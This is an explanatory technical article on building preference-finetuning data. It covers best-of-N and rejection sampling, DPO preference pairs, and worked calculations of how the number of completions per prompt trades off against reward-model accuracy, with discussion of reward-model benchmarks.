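# Completions per prompt and reward-model quality: how to spend compute on preference-finetuning data

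## How sampled completions and a reward model produce training data

Preference finetuning trains a language model toward answers people prefer. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a large body of text, and usually also instruction tuning, in which the model learns from example answers how to respond to questions and requests. Developers use it for qualities that are easier to recognize than to specify, such as helpfulness, tone and safety. The data consists of comparisons because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians.

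Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so many developers gather a limited number of them and train a second model to predict them. They then use that model to evaluate large amounts of text generated by the language model itself. Producing training data this way mainly requires inference compute (the compute used to run existing models), and developers have to decide how much to use and on what.

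The usual pipeline has five steps, which Lambert (2026) sets out in roughly this form in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, developers choose a set of prompts, often the ones they already have from instruction tuning. A language model called the *policy*, usually the model they want to improve, then writes N answers, or *completions*, to each prompt. Sampling is partly random, so the N completions differ. Next, a *reward model* scores each completion together with its prompt. The developers then apply a selection rule to decide which completions to keep, and finally train the policy on those.

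### One prompt, four completions

Suppose the prompt is "Why does bread go stale?" and N is 4. The scores below are invented.

| Completion | Content | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Correct, but a single bare sentence | 0.4 |
| B | Correct explanation, with advice on storage | 1.9 |
| C | Blames drying out alone, which is wrong | −0.7 |
| D | Correct explanation, shorter than B | 1.1 |

*Best-of-N* means sampling N completions and keeping the one with the highest score, which here is B. The simplest next step is to add the prompt and B to a dataset, do the same for every other prompt, and finetune the policy on the result with the ordinary instruction-tuning loss, which raises the probability of each token of B given the tokens before it. This is called *rejection sampling*, after a method in computational statistics that draws from a simple distribution when it cannot draw from a complicated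 one, and discards the draws that fail a test. For language models, the draws come from the current policy and the test uses the reward model's scores.

Rejection sampling discards completions A, C and D, although generating them took as much compute per token as generating B. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, treat this as a weakness. Finetuning on the winners would, with unlimited data, produce a policy whose single completions follow the same distribution as best-of-N winners, but with the data they had, the finetuned model improved only marginally on the starting model.

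The alternative is to build a *preference pair*, which consists of two completions to one prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. The common rule takes the completions with the highest and lowest scores, which in the example makes B chosen and C rejected. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) uses this rule. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) does too, with four completions per prompt, as in the example, sampled from the instruction-tuned model and scored by a judge model. The judge graded completions to safety prompts in whole numbers from 1 to 5, so completions could tie, and the developers broke ties at random. They also dropped any pair in which one completion was more than one and a half times as long as the other, so that the policy would not simply learn a preference about length. A later section compares other selection rules.

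Up to the selection step, the two uses take the same compute, since each generates and scores four completions. They differ in how much of that output is used in training.

Some preference datasets are built without this pipeline. Lambert describes how the developers of two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, took every chosen completion from a large model (Qwen 3 32B) and every rejected one from a small model of the same family (Qwen 3 0.6B). The contrast in each pair comes from the gap between the two models, and there is no number of completions per prompt (N) to choose.

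### Where the scores come from

A reward model learns from pairwise judgements. Annotators see two completions to one prompt and mark the better one. To turn such marks into scores, developers need an assumption about how scores relate to choices, and the standard one is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952. If completion $y_1$ has score $r(x,y_1)$ for prompt $x$ and $y_2$ has score $r(x,y_2)$, the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ is

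$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

In the invented scores, B leads C by 2.6, so the formula gives a 93% chance that a judge prefers B. B leads D by only 0.8, which gives 69%. Even if the scores are exactly right, nearly one judge in three would pick D over B, the completion that best-of-4 keeps.

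Training runs the formula in the other direction. In the common design the reward model begins as a language model; developers replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number at the end of the completion. For each human judgement, with $y_c$ the chosen completion and $y_r$ the rejected one, they minimize

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

The loss is small when the chosen completion scores well above the rejected one and large when the rejected one scores higher. If annotators had compared B with D and picked B, the scores above would give a loss of 0.37. If they had picked D, the loss would be 1.17, and the update would push D's score up and B's down.

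The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every completion about bread changes no predicted preference. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows more generally that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. The judgements therefore determine how completions to one prompt compare with each other, but not, by themselves, whether a 1.9 on bread is better than a 1.4 on tax law. Best-of-N avoids this problem because it compares only completions to the same prompt.

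As Liu and colleagues note, the formula also treats all annotators as if they shared one underlying preference mechanism, whereas real annotators differ in expertise, attention and values. The reward model's score is therefore an estimate of *true quality*, which here means the judgement that careful human raters, or a much better scorer, would give.

Developers can also skip this training and prompt a general language model to grade completions, as the LLM-jp-4 developers did with the open model gpt-oss-120b. Such a grader is called a *generative reward model* if it writes out its reasoning before giving a score. It uses more compute per score because it has to generate the reasoning tokens.

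### What DPO does with a pair

*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy on preference pairs without a reinforcement-learning loop. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the policy during training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for a frozen reference model, normally the policy as it stood at the start. For each completion $y$, take the ratio of the probabilities that the two models give it, and call the logarithm of that ratio $g$:

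$$g(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

The loss for one pair is then

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\, g(y_c) - \beta\, g(y_r)\big).$$

This is again the Bradley-Terry loss, but the score is replaced by $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the completion's current probability and its probability when training began. Rafailov and colleagues derive this substitution from the usual objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to maximize the expected score minus a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from the reference model. The best policy for that objective has a closed form, and solving it for the score gives the scaled log-ratio plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels because the Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference between the scores of two completions of the same prompt.

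At the start both ratios equal 1, their logs are 0, and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If $\beta = 0.1$ and training raises the log-probability of B by 2 and lowers that of C by 8, the gap is 10, the expression in brackets is 1, and the loss falls to 0.31. The loss would also be 0.31 if the log-probability of B had fallen by 3 and that of C by 13. DPO optimizes the margin between the two completions, which can grow even as the policy becomes less likely to write B. Lambert reports that both probabilities often fall, the rejected one faster, and that the practical effect is not well understood.

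The size of each update depends on how badly the policy currently orders the pair. In the example, the weight on the pair starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.27 when the expression in brackets reaches 1, so pairs that the policy already orders correctly have less and less effect on the updates.

This loss does not include the reward model's scores. B scored 2.6 higher than C. Pairing B with D instead would have given a gap of 0.8, but standard DPO would have treated the two pairs alike. The reward model affects training only through which completions are labeled chosen and rejected. If it reverses the labels, DPO trains the policy toward the worse completion.

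Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO to make a separate reward model unnecessary, and in their outline human annotators label the pairs. The pipeline here brings back a reward model as the annotator to reduce cost. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) observes that further completions are relatively cheap while human labels are costly. Four completions make six possible pairs, so a person who compares them two at a time may need to make six judgements, whereas a reward model can order all six pairs by scoring the four texts. When a model does the labelling, completions and labels draw on the same compute budget, so compute can be shifted between them.

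### Paying before training or at every answer

Best-of-N can also be used without training. A deployed system can sample N completions to a user's question, score them, and show the user only the highest-scoring one. Much of the research on best-of-N concerns this use. For instance, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) defines it as an inference-time method. The compute needed to generate each answer grows in proportion to N, as *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) notes. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a cut in throughput by a factor of N.

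When best-of-N is used to make training data, the extra sampling and scoring happen once, before training. With 50,000 prompts and N = 4, the pipeline generates and scores 200,000 completions. After finetuning, the policy answers each question with a single completion and no scoring. Over ten million questions, it generates ten million completions, whereas best-of-4 at answer time would generate and score forty million. The finetuned policy saves three completions per question, so after about 67,000 questions it has saved as many completions as the data required, not counting scoring or the finetuning run.

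Some methods repeat the cycle, sampling again from the improved policy and spending compute again in each round. Sessa and colleagues do this with a small N because applying best-of-2 to a policy that already reproduces best-of-2 is equivalent to applying best-of-4 to the original policy.

A finetuned policy may not match the quality of best-of-N sampling. Amini and colleagues claim the N-fold reduction in compute at answer time only to the extent that finetuning succeeds in imitating best-of-N, and Gui and colleagues got only marginal gains from finetuning on winners. Studies of best-of-N at answer time can therefore show how good the selected completions are, but not how much of that quality the policy will learn. A bad selection in the training data can also affect later answers because it influences the weights, whereas a bad selection at answer time spoils only one answer.

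### What the budget can buy

Let M be the number of prompts. The cost of the data, before any training, is roughly

$$M \times N \times (\text{cost of writing one completion} + \text{cost of scoring it}).$$

A fixed compute budget can go to more completions per prompt (N), a stronger reward model (which is often larger and takes more compute to run), or more prompts (M). Each fixes a different problem. If all four completions about bread had been poor, B would only have been the least bad, and sampling more completions would have raised the chance of getting a good one. If careful raters would have put D above B, the sample already contained a better answer but the reward model scored it too low, so the compute should go to a stronger reward model. If the policy answers questions about bread well but the data contains no questions about tax law, neither change helps, and the developers need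 more prompts.

The benefits of more completions and a better reward model also depend on each other. Lambert remarks that sampling more completions per prompt can help by improving the best one available, but only if the reward model can separate good answers from bad. If the reward model is weak enough, sampling more can even lower the true quality of the selected completions, a failure known as overoptimization. As a first check, he suggests finetuning one copy of the policy on the top-scoring completions and another on completions picked at random from the same samples. If the first copy does no better than the second, either the reward model or the sample is giving no useful signal, and a larger compute budget for the same pipeline would be hard to justify.

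Lambert calls rejection sampling "one of the most widely used yet least documented methods" in preference finetuning. WebGPT, Anthropic's early helpful-and-harmless assistant and Llama 2 Chat all used it, but he finds little published on how to choose the prompts or the reward model, or on where the step belongs in a longer training sequence. In *Lecture 2* of the course that accompanies the book, he says he is puzzled that nobody has produced a fully open reproduction, and guesses that training the reward model involves some subtle tricks.

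## What each extra completion adds

The value of an extra completion depends on how much the policy's answers to the same prompt vary in quality. If all its answers to a prompt about stale bread were equally good, four would be no more useful than one.

Suppose for now that the reward model makes no mistakes, so that its score equals true quality. Let μ be the average quality of the policy's completions to a prompt and σ their standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. If the qualities follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the best of N completions has an expected quality of

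$$\mu + m_N\,\sigma,$$

where $m_N$ is the expected value of the largest of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The value of $m_N$ depends only on N, while μ and σ carry everything specific to the prompt and the policy. The invented bread scores fit this fairly well. They average 0.68 with a standard deviation of 1.10, so the winning score of 1.9 lies 1.11 standard deviations above the average, and $m_4$ is 1.03.

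All the values in this table are arithmetic. The last two columns are explained further on.

| N | $m_N$ | $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ | Win rate against one draw, N/(N+1) | KL bound, ln N − (N−1)/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 66.7% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 | 80.0% | 0.64 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 2.04 | 88.9% | 1.20 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.35 | 94.1% | 1.84 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 2.63 | 97.0% | 2.50 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 2.88 | 98.5% | 3.17 |
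| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 99.0% | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 99.9% | 5.91 |

The third column gives a ceiling on $m_N$. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use the same normal model and cite the classical result that $m_N$ never exceeds $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ and approaches it as N grows. This ceiling grows so slowly that doubling it requires raising N to its fourth power, for instance from 10 to 10,000. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, use it as an approximation for large N. The approximation is poor at the values of N within most developers' budgets, overstating the gain by 62% at N = 4 and still by 15% at N = 1,000.

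The returns diminish mainly because each new completion is less likely to be the best so far. After N completions, one more changes the outcome only if it beats all of them. All N + 1 are equally likely to be the best, so the chance of that is 1/(N+1), or one in five for the fifth completion and one in 65 for the 65th. The average margin by which a new best completion beats the previous best also shrinks, but much more slowly, from 0.67σ for the fifth completion to 0.47σ for the 17th and 0.38σ for the 65th. Multiplying the chance by the margin gives an expected gain of 0.13σ from the fifth completion, 0.03σ from the 17th and 0.006σ from the 65th.

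Going from 2 completions to 4 adds 0.47σ, while going from 32 to 64 adds 0.27σ. Twelve completions give half the gain of a thousand.

### Win rates and distance from the policy

Reward-model scores have no natural unit, so a gain of 1.77σ can be hard to interpret. Gui and colleagues instead use the win rate, which is the probability that the best-of-N completion scores at least as high as a single fresh completion from the same policy. The fresh completion has a 1/(N+1) chance of being the best of all N + 1, so the win rate is N/(N+1). This holds for any score distribution, normal or not, as long as ties almost never occur.

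Win rates against single draws from the starting policy flatten out much sooner than quality does. Between N = 64 and N = 1,000, the win rate rises by only 1.4 percentage points, while the expected quality of the winner rises by another 0.9σ. Improvements at that level therefore barely show up in the win rate.

*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) replaces each reward with the share of the policy's completions to the same prompt that would score lower. This makes rewards comparable across prompts and gives a simple value for one more completion. If the best completion so far beats a share u of what the policy writes, another completion raises the expected share by (1 − u)²/2. That is 0.125 when the best so far beats half of the policy's completions and 0.005 when it beats nine in ten. The method, designed for answering users, draws a first batch and then draws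 a second only if the expected improvement over the best reward so far exceeds the predicted cost.

The last column of the table shows a side effect, measured by *KL divergence*, which is how far one probability distribution lies from another. To calculate it, take the log of the ratio of the first distribution's probability for a completion to the second's, and average this over completions drawn from the first. Developers watch KL divergence because a policy that stays close to its starting point will probably keep the abilities it had. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the same reason for wanting it small.

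Best-of-N changes the probabilities in a simple way. A completion that outscores a share u of the policy's output becomes $N u^{N-1}$ times as likely as before. At N = 4 the very best completions become four times as likely and a median one half as likely. At N = 16 the best become sixteen times as likely, and a median completion about 2,000 times less likely. Averaging the log of that ratio over the selected completions gives

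$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-N comes very close to the best possible trade between win rate and KL divergence. The best policy with the same KL divergence has a win rate less than one percentage point higher, and the difference is largest at N = 2. In their experiments, however, completion length varied widely between models without a matching difference in estimated KL, so readers may notice a change even when the KL divergence is low.

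### When the reward model makes mistakes

Real reward models are only partly right. Let ρ be the correlation between score and true quality among completions to the same prompt. For each completion, write t for the number of standard deviations by which its score exceeds the average score for that prompt. If score and quality are *jointly normal* (both follow bell curves, and a plot of one against the other forms an elliptical cloud), then the quality of a completion is

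$$q = \mu + \sigma\left(\rho\, t + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\; e\right).$$

Here e is another standard normal variable, independent of t. It stands for everything about quality that the score does not reflect.

Best-of-N picks the completion with the largest t, and the expected value of that t is $m_N$. Because e has nothing to do with t, the winner's e is no better than anyone else's, and its expected value is 0. Putting both into the equation gives an expected quality of $\mu + \rho\,\sigma\,m_N$. The gain over a single completion is

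$$\rho\,\sigma\,m_N.$$

A perfect scorer has ρ = 1, which gives the earlier result. When ρ = 0, selection is random, so extra completions don't help.

Yu and colleagues reach an equivalent result by treating the reward model's score as the true reward plus an unrelated error. They find that this error reduces the gain to $1/\sqrt{1+v}$ of what a perfect scorer would give, where v is the variance of the error divided by the variance of true quality. This factor equals ρ. A reward model with ρ = 0.8 has an error variance of 0.56 times the variance of quality, and one with ρ = 0.6 has 1.78 times, so its scores contain more error than quality. Yu and colleagues warn that their setting is a simplification meant to build intuition, not a realistic model of language.

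The winner's score therefore overstates its quality. With ρ = 0.6 and N = 16, the selected completion scores 1.77 standard deviations above average, but its expected true quality is only 1.06 standard deviations above average. The win rates in the table also fall if careful raters decide who wins. With ρ = 0.6, approximate calculations in the same model show best-of-4 beating a fresh completion about 68% of the time instead of 80%, and best-of-64 about 86% instead of 98.5%.

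Extra completions improve preference pairs in two ways. They widen the expected gap in true quality between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of the N completions. This gap is $2\rho\sigma m_N$ because the bell curve is symmetric, so the lowest score lies as far below the average as the highest lies above it. The wider gap also makes it less likely that the truly worse completion is labeled as the chosen one.

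| Reward model | Reversed pairs at N = 2 | At N = 4 | At N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.6 | 30% | 16% | 4% |
| ρ = 0.8 | 20% | 7% | under 1% |

These percentages are rough calculations for pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring completions. They cover only whether the labels are right, and a correctly labeled pair is not necessarily good training data.

### How many completions a better reward model is worth

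Two setups give the same expected quality when their values of $\rho\,m_N$ are equal, because σ cancels. We can therefore calculate how many more completions a weaker reward model needs to match a stronger one. The following values come from that calculation.

| N with ρ = 0.8 | N needed with ρ = 0.7 | N needed with ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 or 6 | 7 or 8 |
| 8 | 12 | 21 or 22 |
| 16 | about 28 | about 66 |
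| 32 | about 68 | about 210 |
| 64 | about 160 | about 670 |

The model with ρ = 0.6 needs almost twice as many completions to match the better model's result at N = 4, four times as many at N = 16, and more than ten times as many at N = 64.

The ratio grows because the gap between the two reward models widens with N, while each extra completion does less to close it. The gap is $0.2\,\sigma\,m_N$, or 0.21σ at N = 4, 0.35σ at N = 16 and 0.47σ at N = 64. To close it, the developer with the weaker model has to sample completions further along the curve, where each adds very little, and the weaker model turns only 60% of that gain into true quality.

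For very large N the relation takes a simple form. Replacing $m_N$ by its ceiling $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ and solving for the number N′ that a reward model with a lower correlation ρ′ needs gives

$$N' = N^{(\rho/\rho')^2}.$$

For 0.8 against 0.6, the exponent is 1.78. The true exponent is smaller at practical sizes, about 1.5 at N = 16, but a weaker reward model still raises the required number of completions to a power rather than multiplying it by a constant.

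The same arithmetic can help a developer whose reward model has ρ = 0.6 choose between doubling N and switching to a reward model with ρ = 0.8.

| Starting N | Gain at present | After doubling N | After moving to ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.62σ | 0.85σ | 0.82σ |
| 16 | 1.06σ | 1.24σ | 1.41σ |
| 64 | 1.41σ | 1.56σ | 1.87σ |

At N = 4 completions per prompt, extra completions and a better reward model add about the same amount. At N = 16 the better reward model adds nearly twice as much as the extra completions, and at N = 64 about three times as much. Because the two effects multiply, each improvement also increases the gain from the other.

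The table leaves out the cost of more completions and of a better reward model. Later sections cover both costs and how to estimate ρ. Raising ρ from 0.6 to 0.8 is also a large improvement, and a developer may not find a reward model that good, regardless of budget.

### Where the normal model fails

The formulas assume that rewards follow a normal curve, but real rewards often don't. Xiao and colleagues used two reward models to score 400 completions to each of two randomly chosen prompts, then plotted the rewards against fitted normal curves. They use the normal curve as a working approximation but note that rewards are often skewed or clustered.

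The shape of the quality distribution has little effect on the expected gain when N is small, but a large effect when N is large. The figures below, again calculated, are the expected gains in standard deviations for a perfect scorer and four distributions.

| Distribution of quality | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.34 |
| Evenly spread between a floor and a ceiling | 1.04 | 1.53 | 1.68 |
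| Mostly ordinary, with a long tail of excellent completions | 1.08 | 2.38 | 3.74 |
| Mostly good, with a long tail of bad completions | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

The long tails are exponential distributions. At N = 4 the first three rows are almost the same, so the normal model is a reasonable guide there even if the true shape is unknown. By N = 64 the largest gain is nearly four times the smallest. The last row probably describes many everyday prompts, which a well-trained policy usually answers well and occasionally gets wrong. On these prompts, four completions give three quarters of the maximum gain from sampling.

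Scores with a maximum have a similar effect. A judge that grades from 1 to 5, like the LLM-jp-4 developers' judge, cannot separate two completions that both get a 5. Once a sample contains several completions that scored 5, more completions mostly add ties.

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) shows that if true rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the expected gain of best-of-N is at most $R_{\max}\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, whatever the shape of the reward distribution. With the KL bound from the first table, this limit is 0.56 $R_{\max}$ at N = 4 and 0.96 $R_{\max}$ at N = 16. From N = 20 it is above $R_{\max}$, which the gain cannot exceed anyway, so the limit is of little use for choosing a budget.

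**Repeated completions.** A duplicate completion takes as much compute to generate as the original and adds nothing. If a policy has ten equally likely answers to a short question, sixteen samples contain about eight different ones, and sixty-four almost always contain all ten. Completions that express the same content in different words add little, because they are nearly equal in quality.

The win-rate and KL formulas are also inexact when completions repeat. Beirami and colleagues show that the KL formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is an upper bound, as is N/(N+1) for the win rate. Their example is a policy with just two outputs, one good and one bad, each with probability one half. At best, best-of-N always gives the good output, so the KL divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69, however large N becomes. The formula gives 3.17 at N = 64 and keeps rising. If ties count as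 half a win, the win rate in this example cannot exceed 75%.

For long completions the correction is usually small. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula overstates the KL divergence by at most 2N(N−1) times the probability that two independent completions are identical. If that probability is one in 10,000 and N is 16, the formula gives 1.84, which is at most 0.05 too high. Gui and colleagues also argue that the correction is small for language models, because any particular long text is very unlikely. The formulas are therefore safe to use for essays and explanations, but not for one-word answers or for a policy that samples almost the same text every time.

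**Prompts the policy always or never answers well.** In some tasks, such as arithmetic, a completion is either right or wrong. If the policy gets a prompt right with probability p, the chance that N completions include at least one correct answer is $1-(1-p)^N$.

| Chance that one completion is right | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 50% | 94% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
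| 1% | 4% | 15% | 47% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Extra completions help most on prompts that the policy sometimes gets right, and they keep helping for much longer when those prompts are hard. A policy that is right nine times in ten gains almost nothing after the first few completions, and one that is never right gains nothing. Jacobson and colleagues likewise observe that simple fact lookups need very little compute, while complex mathematics problems continue to benefit from more. They also note that their formula for expected improvement requires continuous rewards, so it does not apply to pass/fail ones.

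Over a whole dataset, the expected gain in the normal model is $m_N$ times the average of ρσ across prompts. Prompts whose completions hardly differ lower that average, but each still requires compute for N completions.

**Extreme completions.** The formula also assumes that the reward model is as reliable for the highest-scoring completions as for ordinary ones. If so, true quality keeps rising with N, though perhaps very slowly, as long as ρ is above zero. In several experiments, true quality instead rose and then fell. A later section covers these results.

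### What Llama 2's developers measured

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) includes curves that can be compared with the normal model. Touvron and colleagues sampled up to 100 completions per prompt, scored them with their reward model, and averaged the highest score and the median score separately over their training prompts. The highest score rose with N while the median stayed flat, as the normal model predicts, since drawing more completions from the same policy does not change its typical completion. They interpret the gap between the two curves as the potential gain from finetuning on the best completion.

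In the notation used here, that distance is $m_N$ times the standard deviation of the reward-model scores. It measures the improvement in score, not in true quality. With ρ = 0.6, the improvement in true quality, measured in standard deviations, would be 60% of what the curves suggest. Any reward model would produce a rising curve like this, even one that scored completions at random, so the curves are evidence that the policy's scores vary, but not that selection improves the data.

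The curves also depended on *temperature*, a sampling setting. Raising it makes completions more varied by giving unlikely tokens a better chance. For the version of Llama 2-Chat already trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, temperatures between 1.2 and 1.3 gave the highest scores at 10 to 100 completions. The best temperature differed between versions of the model, and Touvron and colleagues conclude that developers with a limited compute budget need to readjust it as training proceeds.

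The formula suggests why the best temperature should also depend on N. Raising the temperature usually increases σ, which improves the best completion, but it can also lower μ because more completions go wrong. Suppose a higher temperature raises σ from 1.0 to 1.2 and lowers the average quality by 0.3. With a perfect scorer, the change helps when $0.2\,m_N$ exceeds 0.3, which happens from N = 10. With ρ = 0.6, it helps only when $0.12\,m_N$ exceeds 0.3, which takes about 100 completions. A temperature that worked with a hundred completions per prompt may therefore be too high for a developer who samples four, especially with a weak reward model.

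This example holds ρ fixed, which may be too optimistic because the policy writes stranger text at high temperatures, and the reward model's training data may have contained little like it. Touvron and colleagues compared temperatures using the reward model's own scores, so their comparison cannot show whether the extra spread was in the quality of the completions or in the reward model's errors.

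## What makes a reward model stronger, and how to test it

A reward model that chooses training data only needs to rank one policy's completions to the same prompt correctly. The within-prompt correlation ρ measures how well it does this across all the completions. Mistakes near the top of the ranking matter most for rejection sampling, because best-of-N keeps only the highest-scoring completion.

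Public benchmarks usually report *pairwise accuracy*, the share of completion pairs in which the better completion gets the higher score. For random pairs of the policy's own completions to one prompt, the normal model of the last section links accuracy to ρ:

$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}.$$

This gives 70% for ρ = 0.6 and 80% for ρ = 0.8, in line with the earlier table of reversed pairs. A benchmark score doesn't convert to ρ this way, because benchmark pairs usually come from other models and often compare a good completion with a plainly flawed one.

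### Equal accuracy, different picks

In the earlier stale bread example, we can treat the invented scores as the true quality of the four completions: 1.9 for B, 1.1 for D, 0.4 for A and −0.7 for C. Two reward models, X and Y, each get one of the six pairs wrong.

| Reward model | Its order, best first | Accuracy | Best-of-4 keeps | Highest against lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | D, B, A, C | 5 of 6 | D (1.1) | D over C, a gap of 1.8 |
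| Y | B, D, C, A | 5 of 6 | B (1.9) | B over A, a gap of 1.5 |

The average quality is 0.68, so selecting with Y gains 1.22 and selecting with X gains 0.42. This makes Y nearly three times as useful for rejection sampling. X does slightly better for preference pairs, because Y's mistake is at the bottom of the list and leads it to pick the wrong completion to reject.

Some newer benchmarks test directly whether a reward model scores the best completion highest. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses sets of four completions of which only one is right, and the reward model succeeds on a set only if it scores that one highest. Random scoring would succeed 25% of the time. *RMGAP* (2026) includes both this measure and pairwise accuracy, along with a check on whether rankings stay the same after paraphrasing. The two accuracies can differ a good deal. With sets of four,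 a reward model that ranks the right completion above 90% of the wrong ones could succeed on anywhere from 70% to 90% of the sets, depending on whether its errors fall in different sets or cluster in a few.

### How well benchmark scores predict selection

RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, consists of pairs of responses. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared 31 open reward models and found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90, scores on newer benchmarks did not consistently improve.

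Malik and colleagues tested whether their benchmark predicts how well a reward model selects completions. They sampled 16 completions per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an instruction-tuned model, on seven test sets covering mathematics, code, factual questions and instruction following. For each prompt, they took the completion that each of 113 reward models scored highest. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of the selected completions. They sampled from a fairly weak model because stronger ones got so many of the 16 completions right that the choice of reward model hardly mattered.

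That correlation covers reward models of very different quality, and the benchmark is less helpful for choosing among good ones. Malik and colleagues give detailed results for eight reward models that share the policy's lineage and training prompts and score between 55.6 and 68.7 on the benchmark. Calculated from those results, the correlation between benchmark score and best-of-16 performance is only about 0.35 within this group. Eight models are too few for a firm estimate, but a lead of a few points is weak evidence that one reward model will select better completions than another.

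Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models for *PPO* (Proximal Policy Optimization), a reinforcement-learning method that keeps updating the policy toward completions with high scores. Of these, the one with the best best-of-16 results, built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, raised the policy's average only from 54.1 to 54.5. Reward models built on the policy's own lineage raised it to about 60, whether they scored 50 or 69 on the benchmark. Selecting training data is more like best-of-16 than PPO, because the reward model ranks a fixed set of completions while the policy stays unchanged. But Malik and colleagues did not finetune on the winners, so their results don't show whether a mismatch in lineage does any harm there. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also checks a benchmark's ranking against both best-of-16 and PPO.

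*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the difference. Methods such as PPO also need *reward variance*, which means that the scores of the policy's likely completions must be far enough apart. Razin and colleagues took a perfectly accurate scorer and squeezed its scores together without changing their order. Reinforcement learning with the squeezed scores improved true quality more slowly than reinforcement learning with less accurate reward models. Best-of-N would pick the same completions before and after the squeezing, and they prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. Developers who select by rank can therefore ignore reward variance, unless they also filter pairs by the size of the score gap.

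Their experiments also show how misleading it can be to test a reward model on other models' completions. They trained five reward models, varying the share of prompts whose training pairs came from the policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The remaining pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of completions by other models. A separate, high-quality reward model supplied the true preferences. The implied ρ comes from the formula above.

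| Training prompts with the policy's own pairs | Accuracy on the policy's completions | Implied ρ | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 0.48 | 63.0% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 0.47 | 73.2% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 0.43 | 75.8% |
| 25% | 61.6% | 0.36 | 75.4% |
| 0% | 58.7% | 0.27 | 76.2% |

A developer who chose by UltraFeedback results would pick the reward model in the bottom row, which is the worst of the five for this policy. Under the normal model, that reward model would need about 19 completions per prompt to match the top-row reward model with four.

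### More parameters

Larger reward models usually score higher, but the gain is often modest for the extra compute they need. Using the same training data, Malik and colleagues trained a reward model from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that scored 72.8 on RewardBench 2 and one from the 70B version that scored 76.1. Running the benchmark took about 30 minutes for an average 70B model and 8 minutes for an average 8B model. Training took 1,280 GPU-hours for each 70B model, compared with 64 GPU-hours per pass over the data for an 8B model.

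The choice of starting model mattered more than size. A reward model built on the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.9, 7.9 points below the one built on the instruction-tuned version, though both take the same compute to run. On mathematics, a reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6, compared with 69.9 for the 70B Llama.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained reward models of several sizes on one dataset. Those built on Qwen3 averaged 70.9 over seven benchmarks with 0.6 billion parameters, 75.2 with 1.7 billion, 77.8 with 4 billion and 79.3 with 8 billion. The researchers emphasize that the 1.7B model beat the best earlier open 70B model, which averaged 73.8. On RewardBench 2, though, the 1.7B model scored 68.3 and the 70B model 76.5. Much of that gap comes from questions with several right answers, but the 1.7B model was also eight points behind on factuality, the domain whose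 scores Malik and colleagues found to track best-of-16 results most closely. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, its selections did not keep improving as the number of completions grew, while the selections of the other seven new reward models did so on every task.

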